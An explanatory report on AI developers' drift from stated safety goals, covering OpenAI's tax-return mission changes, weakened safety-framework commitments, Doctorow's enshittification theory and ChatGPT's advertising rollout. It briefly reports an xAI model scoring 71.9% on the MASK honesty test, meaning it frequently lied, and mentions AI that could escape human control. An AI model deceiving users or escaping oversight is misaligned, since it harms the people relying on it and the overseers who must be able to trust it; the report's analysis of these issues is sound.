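# Platform enshittification, market pressure and AI developers' drift from their stated goals

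## Stated goals, drift and the explanations offered

Several companies that build the most capable AI systems began with a public promise to put safety, or the good of humanity, ahead of profit. Many have since loosened or rewritten such promises, and observers disagree about why. Some blame the market, arguing that AI developers face the same pressures as other technology firms, including the pattern of decline that the writer Cory Doctorow named enshittification, in which a platform first serves its users, then its business customers and finally only its owners. Others blame weak legal structures, the founders themselves, or the habits of fast-growing organisations.

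OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has an unusually clear written record of its stated mission, because its non-profit body must briefly describe that mission in a yearly tax return to the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The description has legal weight, since the IRS can use it to judge whether a charity is keeping to the purpose that earned its tax exemption. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) copied out and compared the descriptions for every tax year from 2016 to 2024.

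| Tax years | Core of the mission | Change from the version before |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, 2017 | To "advance digital intelligence" in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", and to do so "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; also to "help the world build safe AI technology" | |
| 2018, 2019 | The same | OpenAI drops the sentence about building AI as part of a larger community and openly sharing its plans |
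| 2020 | The same | "As a whole" goes |
| 2021 | To "build general-purpose artificial intelligence" that "benefits humanity", still free of the need for financial return | OpenAI will now "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" itself, where it had meant to help the world do so |
| 2022, 2023 | To build AI that "safely benefits humanity", still free of the need for financial return | "Safely" comes in |
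| 2024 | "To ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | Everything else goes, including "safely" and the phrase about financial return |

Press accounts have gotten this history slightly wrong. In the Fortune article *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, Gioino (2026) counted six changes and reported that "safely" appeared in every earlier filing. The nine returns contain six wordings, so there were five changes, and "safely" appears only in the returns for 2022 and 2023. Every version before 2024 did mention safe AI technology, however, so the 2024 version is the first with no reference to safety.

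Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University management professor who first noticed the deletion, reads it as a signal that OpenAI now ranks profit above the safety of its products. OpenAI's answer, which Gioino quotes, is that the words changed "to serve the same goal". That answer has some support. OpenAI's public charter had contained almost the same short sentence since 2018, so the tax return adopted wording that the company already used. The 2024 filing itself, OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, which chief executive Sam Altman signed on 17 November 2025, also still refers to AI that "safely benefits humanity" in its account of the year's work. The deletion is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI behaves, but its legal implications are more troubling. OpenAI declares in the same return that its related companies are legally bound to pursue the non-profit's mission. Because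 that mission no longer mentions safety, Ebrahim expects that outsiders will find it hard to hold the boards to account for safety.

### What counts as drift

A *stated goal* is a purpose that a developer has declared publicly, for example in a mission statement or charter. OpenAI's goal of benefiting all of humanity is so broad that nobody could show on any particular day that the company had failed to meet it. A *commitment* is a specific, checkable promise about conduct, such as not releasing a model until a named safeguard is in place.

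Most of the relevant commitments are in safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, identifies "if-then commitments" as a key part of these frameworks. In such a commitment, a developer promises to take a certain step if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. For instance, in its August 2025 framework, Elon Musk's company xAI ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty.

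*Drift* is the movement of an organisation's conduct or wording away from its stated goals, whether or not anyone intended it. The definition covers both conduct and wording because one can change without the other. Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the work of a watchdog called the Midas Project, reports that one week after publishing its rule, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% on MASK. The company argued that the threshold did not apply to a model for programmers. Its conduct had changed, but the wording of the rule had not. OpenAI did change the wording in its tax returns, and its conduct has to be judged separately. The definition leaves out intention because the rival explanations disagree about it. Some require an executive who prefers money to safety, while others could apply even if everyone at the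 company were sincere.

Drift is easy to confuse with a reasoned change of mind. A developer may keep its goal and drop a rule that served it badly. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (its published rules tying more capable models to stronger safeguards), defends the policy's 2026 rewrite on these grounds. He thinks the old rules put pressure on the company to find its own models harmless. Whether such a defence holds depends on the reasons for the change and on what replaced the old rule. Outsiders often cannot judge this. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks for the non-profit SaferAI and concluded that, where a company publishes no log of changes with reasons, observers cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening.

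*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, compared successive versions of the frameworks with what each developer had published about the revision. On a strict reading, a reader of the developer's own account could not have identified 252 of 392 substantive changes (64%). The figure falls to 30% on a lenient reading, which only requires the company to mention the general class of promise that changed. Weakenings went unexplained more often than strengthenings, at 70% against 52% on the strict reading. Zhu rightly declines to infer motive, since the staff who write a change log may simply emphasise the additions they are proud of. But when a company doesn't explain a change of mind, outsiders have no reasons to assess, and it is hard to give the company credit for the change.

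*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) classifies each passage of OpenAI's safety framework by whether it demands, requests or merely allows an action. It finds that the framework requests the evaluation of a small minority of AI risks and demands the evaluation of none. The framework also leaves the chief executive free to deploy systems with more dangerous capabilities, especially if other developers do so. A company that uses such a freedom breaks no commitment, but it may have drifted earlier, when it loosened a firm promise. Zhu records a sentence saying that a safety case (the structured argument that a system is safe enough) "will be updated" through adversarial testing, which the next version changed to "may be updated if deemed necessary". Similarly, Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold as AI research speeding up to,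 for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate, but the following version kept the acceleration and dropped the number.

Stelling and colleagues scored AI companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used loose phrases like "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development. The criteria are demanding, and the researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a young field. Low scores also matter for measuring drift, because a company that committed to little at the start has few commitments to abandon later.

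A product can get worse without its developer drifting from its stated goals, because a chatbot that becomes slower or fills up with advertisements may not violate any goal the developer declared. Drift can also happen while products improve, as when OpenAI's models became far more capable over the same years that its mission statement lost its references to safety. Degradation and drift overlap only when a developer has promised to serve its users and then degrades the service to earn more from them.

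### The developers

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory in 2015, largely because they wanted to develop artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) before Google did, according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism*. OpenAI added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, and Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by 2024. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the stock, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. Two months later, the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment in OpenAI.

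Former OpenAI staff, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021 and presented it as a more careful alternative. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Its investors include Amazon and Google, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake, elects a majority of its board.

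Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory. Google's publicly traded parent company, Alphabet, owns the laboratory outright and funds it mostly from advertising income. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is also publicly traded and depends on advertising, and its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls a majority of the shareholder votes. Musk founded xAI in 2023 with his own money and that of private investors, and merged it into his rocket company, SpaceX, in early 2026.

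OpenAI and Anthropic made public benefit their founding purpose, so they can drift from a founding goal in a way that Meta, which began as a social network, cannot. But all five companies have made commitments. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the major US developers promised governments that they would write safety frameworks and follow them.

### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition, is the broadest outside scorecard of the developers. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could escape human control), governance and accountability, and information sharing. They relied mainly on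 public documents and press reports, and added a survey that five of the companies answered.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the domains closest to their own fields. The grading scales describe absolute standards, so a company gets no credit for beating its rivals. The indicators had no fixed weights, and reviewers could emphasise what they thought critical. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the domain grades to get an overall score on the American grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

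Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66). OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each received a C, although one passage of the institute's text gives OpenAI a C+. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth with a D+. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, and its grade dropped from a D to an F. Among the Chinese developers, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D- and DeepSeek failed. The French company Mistral also failed.

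Part of xAI's fall may come from changes in the assessment. For the first time since the Index began, xAI did not return the survey. The new edition also adds two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, to the current harms domain, where xAI received an F. But the reviewers also had substantive criticisms. Among other things, they cited reports that people had used xAI's Grok model to make sexual images of minors, and noted that xAI had no procedure linking a dangerous test result to a decision about release.

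The institute's finding most relevant to drift is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached specified danger lines. It says Anthropic once committed to pausing and now promises only to consider it, depending on what competitors do. It also says OpenAI has left itself room to adjust its requirements in response to rivals' behaviour, Google DeepMind has effectively voided the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks, and Meta has "backslided" similarly. It adds that all four once banned military uses of their systems and have since reversed course.

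The institute is a campaigning group, which raises the question of how far to trust its marks. In a two-page summary of the Index, it says that competitive pressure may reward profit over safety and that it wants to create reputational pressure in the other direction. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises developers who publish their models for others to adapt, because the safety controls then rest with the businesses that use them.

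The institute acknowledges other limits. It relies mainly on what companies choose to disclose and cannot verify their claims, so it struggles to distinguish poor practice from poor transparency. It also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C reflects agreement or the average of an A and an F.

A panel of worried experts probably grades the whole industry harshly. This affects the ranking less, because the same reviewers graded every company, and it has little bearing on the claim about pause pledges, which anyone can check against the documents. Zhu, who did not grade the companies, coded changes including the removal of Anthropic's unilateral pause commitments, a new OpenAI clause allowing it to adjust safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without them, and a new provision letting Google DeepMind weigh the extra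 risk its models add to that of competitors' models. The charge against Meta has weaker support, since in the institute's published detail it comes from a single reviewer's comment.

The overall grade, however, is a poor gauge of drift. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Anthropic 2.64, OpenAI 2.10, Google DeepMind 1.76 and Meta 1.06. All four scores had risen a year later, in July 2026, yet the institute accuses the same four companies of retreating from their pledges. Changes in the indicators and the panel may account for some of the rise. But a company's average across six domains can also rise if it publishes more, tests more and protects whistleblowers better while giving up its most expensive promise.

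### Counting kept and weakened commitments

Two independent studies have tried to count commitments directly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises that AI companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. It broke the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave a company a point wherever its own public documents showed that it had done what it said. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was 53%.

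Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A zero in this study may mean only that a company disclosed nothing, and companies have good reasons not to reveal how they guard their most valuable files. The scores are therefore closer to a minimum estimate of what companies do than a full measure of it. They also cover nothing after 2024, so they miss the revisions that caused the most argument.

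Zhu's more recent count is better suited to studying drift because it follows each commitment over time. He matched every commitment in one public version of a safety framework to its counterpart in the next, and recorded whether the developer had kept it, strengthened it, weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document. He counted only substantive changes, such as a change to a commitment's scope, the threshold that triggers it, or the strength of the obligation. Across twelve revisions by seven developers, he found 306 such changes to existing commitments, of which 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The developers also added 173 new commitments.

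The table below puts Zhu's figures, summed for each of the five developers, next to their Index scores.

| Developer | Index score, July 2025 | Index score and grade, July 2026 | Commitments weakened, removed or relocated (Zhu) | Strengthened (Zhu) | Added (Zhu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 (C+) | 103 | 14 | 48 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 (C) | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 (C) | 23 | 17 | 19 |
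| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 (D+) | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 (F) | 43 | 23 | 22 |

Anthropic has both the best grade and by far the most weakened commitments. Both can be true because the Index measures how much a company does and promises now, while Zhu measures whether its commitments are getting stronger or weaker. Anthropic had published long and detailed policies, so it had more to weaken, and the figure comes from only two large revisions. (Zhu left out five others because Anthropic had published marked-up copies showing every edit.) Raw totals therefore make the company that promised most look worse. Of the changes to existing promises, 94% of OpenAI's weakened them, against 88% of Anthropic's. Meta's 57 additions seem to come from a company that started late and was filling in a thin document.

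The study has weaknesses that could change these numbers. Zhu worked alone and used Claude, a model made by Anthropic, for the first round of coding. Other runs and versions of Claude did the checks, so no second human coded the texts independently. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened when it became stricter in one respect and looser in another, though leaving those cases out lowers the share only from 75% to 70%. His definition of a commitment is also broader than the one used here, since it includes statements as soft as "may" or "could". Every change counts equally, so the loss of a pledge to pause has the same weight as the replacement of three named councils by an unspecified "governance function".

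Neither study covers how companies have acted since 2024 on promises they have not rewritten or withdrawn. The evidence on that consists of individual cases, which tend to be disputed. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. Gallagher reports that critics thought this classification should have triggered safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also act on their own over long periods. No outside body existed to settle the dispute before the release, and anyone counting broken commitments would have to take a side in many cases like it.

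### Six explanations and the evidence that could separate them

Writers offer six main explanations. The first is platform decay, in which developers treat users generously until switching costs (the money, time, data or habits a customer loses by moving to a rival) lock them in, and then extract value from them. The second is that whoever pays for the computers gains a say over the goals. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call this pressure amoral drift when it turns a company with social aims into a profit maximiser even though its owners care about those aims. Competition could also cause drift through race dynamics, in which each developer takes less care than it would like because it fears losing ground to the others. A fourth explanation is that the non-profit boards, trusts and public benefit charters meant to protect the mission lacked the power or the will to do so. Some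 critics look instead to the founders, whose wealth, ambition and personal control may pull a company away from what they once promised. The last explanation is internal, and sociologists call it goal displacement, the process by which an organisation's means, such as growth or survival, become its ends.

These accounts overlap, and more than one may be true of the same company. Three kinds of evidence can help to tell them apart.

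Timing is the most obvious way to test these explanations. If investors cause drift, promises should weaken around the times when a developer needs money, and if competition does, they should weaken after a rival pulls ahead. OpenAI's mission statement shows how hard this test can be to apply. Altman signed the tax return that left out "safely" a few weeks after the restructuring that investors had demanded, which fits the investor explanation well. But the word had first appeared in the return for 2022, three years after Microsoft's first investment, and investor pressure doesn't explain why OpenAI would have added it then. The dates are also imprecise, because OpenAI can sign a return almost a year after the period it covers.

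The explanations can also be tested by comparing developers. Race dynamics should act on all five companies, whoever owns them, whereas pressure from outside investors should be weaker at Google DeepMind, whose parent can fund it from advertising. If goal displacement is the main cause, drift should increase with an organisation's size and age. These comparisons can count against an explanation more easily than they can establish one, because there are only five companies and they differ in ownership, founders, products and starting promises all at once.

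Decisions that cost a developer money are rarer, but they are better evidence of its goals than its mission statement, which it can keep or reword at almost no cost. Turning down a contract or holding back a finished model is expensive, and a company that only maximised profit would do it only if it expected to be repaid through reputation, recruitment or the goodwill of regulators. Assessing such a decision therefore means asking how much the developer gave up and whether it could have known at the time that the decision would be profitable.

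## How enshittification works

Cory Doctorow, a Canadian science-fiction writer and digital rights campaigner, developed the theory of platform decay to explain why shopping sites and social networks get worse. He set it out in *Tiktok's enshittification*, a January 2023 essay on his blog, Pluralistic. A platform here is a business that makes money by connecting two groups, such as buyers and sellers. In Doctorow's account, a platform declines in three stages, turning on its users and then on its business customers before it dies.

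### Facebook, stage by stage

Doctorow follows Facebook through the whole sequence in *My McLuhan lecture on enshittification* (2024). When Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, many of the people it wanted were on Rupert Murdoch's Myspace. Facebook promised them privacy and a feed containing only posts from people they had chosen to follow, and investors' money paid for this. Facebook also had network effects, meaning that it became more useful to each person as more people joined, which made it hard to leave. Someone who left alone would lose touch with their friends, and a few hundred friends could hardly agree on when to leave together and where to go.

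In the second stage, Facebook used this captive audience to attract business customers. It sold advertisers cheap ads targeted using personal data it had promised not to collect, and it spent heavily on preventing fraud. It gave publishers free traffic by showing excerpts from their articles to users who had never asked for them. Both groups came to depend on Facebook's audience.

Facebook then took value back from users, advertisers and publishers. It showed users fewer posts from accounts they followed and filled the space with ads and paid posts. Advertisers paid more while Facebook did less to prevent fraud, so fewer real people saw their ads. Publishers had to put more of each article on Facebook over time, and eventually had to pay to reach readers who had already subscribed to them. Doctorow describes a similar pattern at Amazon, which sold goods below cost for years and, by his 2023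 figure, takes more than 45% of the price of independent sellers' sales.

He thinks a platform at this point is fragile, because the company tries to leave users just enough value to keep them. A scandal can drive some of them away, and each departure gives the others less reason to stay. But the economist Paul Krugman notes in *The General Theory of Enshittification* that Facebook's user numbers have levelled off without crashing, and he suspects that Doctorow's "then, they die" is wishful thinking. Doctorow also infers Facebook's intentions from its conduct and doesn't measure how much value its users lost, so his history illustrates the theory better than it proves it.

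The sequence depends on what Doctorow calls twiddling, a digital platform's ability to change prices, rankings and other terms from moment to moment and separately for each user. In his example, from the 2024 Locus column *No One Is the Enshittifier of Their Own Story*, Uber's algorithm offers more money to drivers who turn down many jobs. Once a driver starts accepting more of them, the algorithm lowers the pay in small steps, based on how the driver responded to the last offer. Drivers gradually give up the side jobs that let them be choosy, and then their pay falls. Doctorow remarks that the coal bosses of the past would have liked to do this but could not have hired enough payroll clerks. The changing terms also make it hard for customers and workers to tell what deal they are getting.

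### The four constraints and how they failed

Doctorow thinks many platforms got worse at about the same time because four constraints on companies failed. Platforms have always been able to twiddle, so that ability cannot explain the timing. He reasons that when many independent companies change in the same way at once, something in their environment must have changed. He rejects the popular idea that the end of near-zero interest rates was responsible, since Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and Google were all in decline before then. He also doubts that new leaders explain it, because Google got worse when its founders came back to oversee its push into AI.

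Competition was the first constraint to disappear. A company that fears losing its customers is careful about prices and quality. But from around the 1980s, competition authorities adopted the "consumer welfare" doctrine, which treated a monopoly as evidence that customers liked the product. Governments let large companies merge with their rivals and buy small ones before they became a threat. Facebook, for example, bought Instagram after Mark Zuckerberg noticed that Facebook's users were moving there. In *The 40-year economic mistake that let Google conquer (and enshittify) the world*, Doctorow blames the economists who assumed that new competitors would appear as soon as a monopolist began to abuse its position.

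Regulation weakened as a result. Hundreds of small companies can't agree on what to ask of a government, but five large ones can, and they have the profits to pay for lobbying. Doctorow's example is the enforcement of European privacy law. Facebook and Google have their European headquarters in Ireland, whose data regulator, he says, handled fewer than 20 major cases a year while Germany's handled more than 500.

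Doctorow calls the next constraint self-help, meaning users' ability to modify a product or escape it. Suppose a manager calculates that making ads 20% more invasive will raise revenue per user by 2%. If a fifth of users respond by installing an ad-blocker, the company earns nothing from them and 2% more from everyone else, so total revenue falls by about 18%. On the open web, the manager has to take that risk seriously.

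In a phone app the risk almost disappears, because an ad-blocker would have to remove the app's encryption, and the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 makes supplying such a tool a crime. A first offence can bring five years in prison and a $500,000 fine. Facebook once gave people a program that logged in to their Myspace accounts and copied their messages across, so that they could switch without losing touch with friends who had stayed behind. Doctorow says Facebook would now sue anyone who built a similar tool for its own users. The 1998 act also protects printer makers. According to *cory doctorow on enshittification and resistance*, the Tanner Humanities Center's summary of one of his talks, digital locks that shut out rival cartridges have raised the price of ink to roughly $10,000 a gallon.

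The last constraint was the bargaining power of employees. Skilled technology workers were scarce, so they could refuse to make a product worse and easily find another job. Companies had also recruited them with a sense of mission, through mottoes such as Google's "don't be evil". That sense of mission persuaded people to work extremely long hours, but also made them angry when managers asked them to spoil what they had built. Mass layoffs then weakened their position. Google, for instance, dismissed 12,000 people in 2023, six months after a share buyback that Doctorow says would have paid their salaries for 27 years.

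The dates fit this account only loosely. Competition enforcement had weakened, and the law on digital locks had passed, before Facebook opened to the public with a generous service. By Doctorow's account, Facebook had already been in decline for years when the layoffs came. He could reply that weak enforcement takes decades to produce concentrated markets, but then the theory is little help in predicting when a particular company will start treating its users worse.

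### Why decay needs no villain

If the constraints explain the decline, a platform can get worse without its managers becoming worse people. In the Locus column *Don't Be Evil* (2023), Doctorow rejects the story that good people built the early internet and bad people ruined it, because institutions created and maintained those services. He argues that technology executives always tried to move value from users to investors, as much and as often as they could. In his account, they made good products because they feared the consequences of not doing so, and they mistook that fear for virtue. They believe they are behaving as they always have, but they can now adjust their services more easily to move that value.

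Inside a company, this happens through arguments between colleagues. While the constraints hold, someone who objects to more intrusive advertisements can warn that customers will leave, the company might face a fine or engineers will resign. Without those constraints, the objector can only say that the change is wrong, while its supporters can cite a revenue forecast. People who argue for quality therefore lose more of these disputes, even if the company employs as many of them as before.

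Doctorow's real-life example is Google Search. In *Episode 306* of the podcast News Over Noise, he described memos that came out in a US antitrust trial and recorded "an extraordinary internal conflict" at Google in 2019. In *The specific process by which Google enshittified its search* (2024), he endorsed the writer Ed Zitron's case against one Google executive, Prabhakar Raghavan. This fits poorly with a theory that can explain decay without blaming individuals, as does his claim in the McLuhan lecture that the framework traces decay to "specific decisions made by named people". Perhaps individuals determine which harmful proposals a company considers, and the constraints determine which proposals succeed. In that case character still matters, because a company whose leaders rarely made such proposals would take longer to decay.

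### The economics of switching costs

The economics behind the theory is older than the internet. A customer's surplus is the value they get from a service beyond what they pay for it. Suppose a rival offers a user a surplus of 10, but switching would reduce that by 6 through lost contacts, data and effort. Switching is then worth 4, so the user will stay as long as the current service provides slightly more than 4. If the current service also started at 10, the company can take away almost 6 through higher prices, more advertisements or lower quality. If the user would lose nothing by switching, the company can't take any of the surplus, because any reduction would send the user to the rival.

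The table, which is also illustrative, shows what happens when the numbers change.

| Surplus the rival offers | Cost of switching | Surplus at which the user leaves | Most the company can take from a starting surplus of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Anything below 10 | Nothing |
| 10 | 6 | Below 4 | Almost 6 |
| 7 | 6 | Below 1 | Almost 9 |
| 10 | 3 | Below 7 | Almost 3 |

The third row shows that weak competition makes lock-in worse, because the user has less to gain from leaving when the rival's service is poor too. The last row shows why Doctorow thinks a decayed platform is fragile. If some of a user's friends leave Facebook and the cost of following them falls from 6 to 3, a surplus of 5 is no longer enough to keep the user there.

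Companies can anticipate all this, so they are willing to pay for customers they expect to lock in. If each user will eventually yield 6, a company can afford to spend up to 6 on attracting one, ignoring interest. Economists call this kind of low opening price penetration pricing. According to Michigan Public's *A theory why the internet is going down the toilet* (2025), Doctorow alleges that Amazon's and Uber's early prices were so low that they amounted to predatory pricing, which means selling below cost to drive competitors out of business.

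Krugman wrote a small mathematical model of a business with network effects. In it, the most profitable strategy is to offer a good deal while the customer base grows and then raise the price in a single jump, after which the base stops growing but does not shrink. The model leaves out quality, so customers lose only through the higher price. He expects the process to be more gradual in practice, partly because companies can hide a gradual change better.

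Introductory offers make it harder to say whether users lose overall. If several companies compete hard for new customers, their offers may be worth as much to users as what the winner takes later. In *"Enshittification", Explained*, platform economist Paul Belleflamme argues that tougher terms after a generous start can be acceptable if the total value of the service keeps growing, but that exploitation is a real risk when the early offer was weak and the later extraction is strong. He also doubts that a platform can take all the value, because users create much of it for one another and it shrinks when they leave. Since some large platforms have maintained or improved their service, he treats decay as a strong tendency rather than a law.

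### Whether the word adds anything

Some critics think Doctorow has only renamed a familiar idea. The flyingpenguin blog post *Cory Doctorow's Enshitification Campaign is Just Econ 101* makes this objection in its title. Krugman, who admires the term, thinks Doctorow applies it too narrowly, because the same logic covers any business with network effects. The pattern may not even require network effects. Columbia House, an American record club founded in the 1950s, sold new members a dozen records for a penny and then held them to an agreement to buy more at its regular prices.

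Doctorow replies in *Leaving Twitter had no effect on NPR's traffic* (2023) that many middlemen want to squeeze their customers and suppliers, but grocers and oil companies cannot rearrange their business in an instant, as a digital service can. A worked example suggests he has a point. Suppose three users could each get a surplus of 10 from a rival, but switching would cost them 2, 6 and 9. A company that must treat them all alike does best by taking almost 6 from each, which loses the first user and gains almost 12 in total. A company that can set separate terms for each user takes almost 2, 6 and 9, or almost 17 in total, and loses nobody. Twiddling therefore lets a company extract more, although it can extract anything only because switching is costly.

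Doctorow rejected another defence of the platforms, that users who stay must still value the service, on a podcast with the journalist Bethany McLean and Luigi Zingales, one of the two economists behind the idea of amoral drift. According to ECGI's summary of the episode, *how to stop enshttification before it kills the internet ft cory doctorow*, he blamed rules that had allowed high switching costs and the elimination of competitors. His answer is sound but limited, because a user who stays for a surplus of 5 when a rival offers 10 has shown only that switching costs outweigh the gain.

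Some critics on the left complain that enshittification is just another word for capitalism. Doctorow disagrees because companies also pursued profit twenty years ago, when capitalism still left room for a much better internet. If he is right, the pursuit of profit alone doesn't explain the decline, and the strength of the constraints on companies also matters.

### From products to missions

Several critics make a similar argument about AI companies' founding promises. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, accused it of repeating Facebook's mistakes. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* quotes her warning that the "erosion of OpenAI's principles" to increase engagement may already have begun. City AM's *Should we be worried that AI's referees are leaving the pitch?* links her departure and those of other safety researchers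 to the pressure to make money from systems that cost billions of dollars to build and run.

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in the same month and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. The technology news site The Decoder blames commercialisation and Anthropic's need to raise billions of dollars (*Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*). Nick Couldry's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (Jacobin, 2026) blames the pursuit of profit across the whole industry. Some writers on AI safety forums go furthest and apply the entire cycle to AI. In their account, an idealistic mission produces a good service, pressure for profit degrades it, and the company ends up powerful enough to reshape its surroundings.

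These writers agree that commercial pressure changes what a company does, but Hitzig's argument is the closest to Doctorow's. She worries about what a company might do to people who have already confided in its product. The Decoder attributes the change to investors, an explanation that would hold even if every customer were free to leave.

Doctorow's theory is about harm to locked-in customers, but safety commitments mostly protect people who may never have been customers. If someone uses an AI model to attack a hospital's computers, for example, the victims are the hospital and its patients. Suppose a safeguard costs the developer 3 per user, is worth nothing to the user and spares outsiders an expected loss of 20. Dropping the safeguard saves the developer 3 per user and gives users no reason to leave, even if switching is free. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders an externality,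 and a company can cause it without locking anybody in.

Weaker safeguards may even please customers. A model that refuses fewer legitimate requests, or that reaches the market sooner because the developer tested it less, gives its users a larger surplus. That would resemble the first stage of Doctorow's scheme, when the company is still generous. It would also fit how the leading AI developers loosened their commitments while their models improved rapidly. Competition for customers, which restrains platforms in Doctorow's account, could therefore push AI developers towards taking more risk.

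The four constraints also apply unevenly. A bystander cannot switch to a competitor or install a blocker against a model that somebody else is using. Regulators can act for people who are not customers, so losing regulation would matter at least as much for safety as it does for prices. Employees may be the closest match to the platform case. Like Google with its motto, a developer that recruits people by promising safety will have employees who object when the promise weakens. But their objections restrain the company only if it would struggle to replace them.

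The gap is narrower for some commitments. Promises about privacy, or about not encouraging emotional dependence on a chatbot, do protect users, and a company can weaken them just as it can add advertisements. Business customers may also see a developer's safety record as part of what they are buying, because they could face lawsuits or embarrassment if a model caused harm. If so, weakening a safety commitment lowers their surplus, and the developer can do this only until the loss exceeds the cost of switching.

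Doctorow's logic might also extend to people who support a developer because of its mission. A promise to put safety first can work like an introductory offer, attracting staff, donors and the goodwill of officials when the company needs them most. Supporters cannot take back some of what they give, such as years of research or an early donation. On this view, they are locked in, and the developer can weaken its promise until they would rather leave despite what they would lose. If that is right, promises should last longest at developers whose supporters can most easily take their work or money elsewhere.

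## Whether AI assistants are being degraded for revenue

OpenAI began selling advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, a few weeks after publishing the rules it meant to follow. ChatGPT is therefore a good test of Doctorow's account, because anyone can compare those rules with what OpenAI did next. A developer could also make more money from an assistant by training it to keep people coming back, or by cutting its running costs in the hope that users won't notice.

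### Advertising in ChatGPT

At Harvard in 2024, Sam Altman called advertising a "last resort" for OpenAI and the combination of ads with AI "uniquely unsettling". (The Hacker News' *OpenAI to Show Ads in ChatGPT for Logged-In U.S. Adults* (2026) dates the talk to May, and Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users* to October.) He complained that Google's ad-funded search results depended on "doing badly for the user". By November 2025 he was no longer "totally against" ads. He still thought it would be "catastrophic" to take money for ranking one product above another, but he could accept transaction fees or ads that did not affect recommendations. OpenAI's launch of ads reversed Altman's stated view but did not break a promise, because he had expressed opinions rather than made commitments.

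On 16 January 2026, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that the company would soon begin testing ads in the United States. The ads would appear below answers for logged-in adults on the Free plan and on Go, a subscription costing $8 a month. OpenAI would not show them near topics such as health, mental health and politics, or to accounts that it believed belonged to people under 18.

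OpenAI presented ads in ChatGPT as a way to widen access. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as 'Strong Business Model'* (2026), finance chief Sarah Friar argued in Davos that the company's mission covered people who could not pay as well as those who could. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) points instead to internal documents that projected a $14 billion loss by the end of the year. Both explanations can be true, because free users cost money to serve.

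The test started on 9 February, and OpenAI then expanded it quickly. It has shown ads only to Free and Go users throughout.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Reach or revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | Started the US test, with a reported minimum spend of $200,000 per advertiser | United States |
| 26 March | Announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand | Revenue at a pace of $100 million a year |
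| 5 May | Opened a self-service Ads Manager and let advertisers pay per click | |
| 11 August | Confirmed launches in the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea | Nine countries |
| 18 August | Announced ads in 31 European countries | |
| 31 August | Extended self-service buying to India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa | Revenue at a pace of $1 billion a year |
| 23 September | Added seven Asian markets | More than 60 countries |
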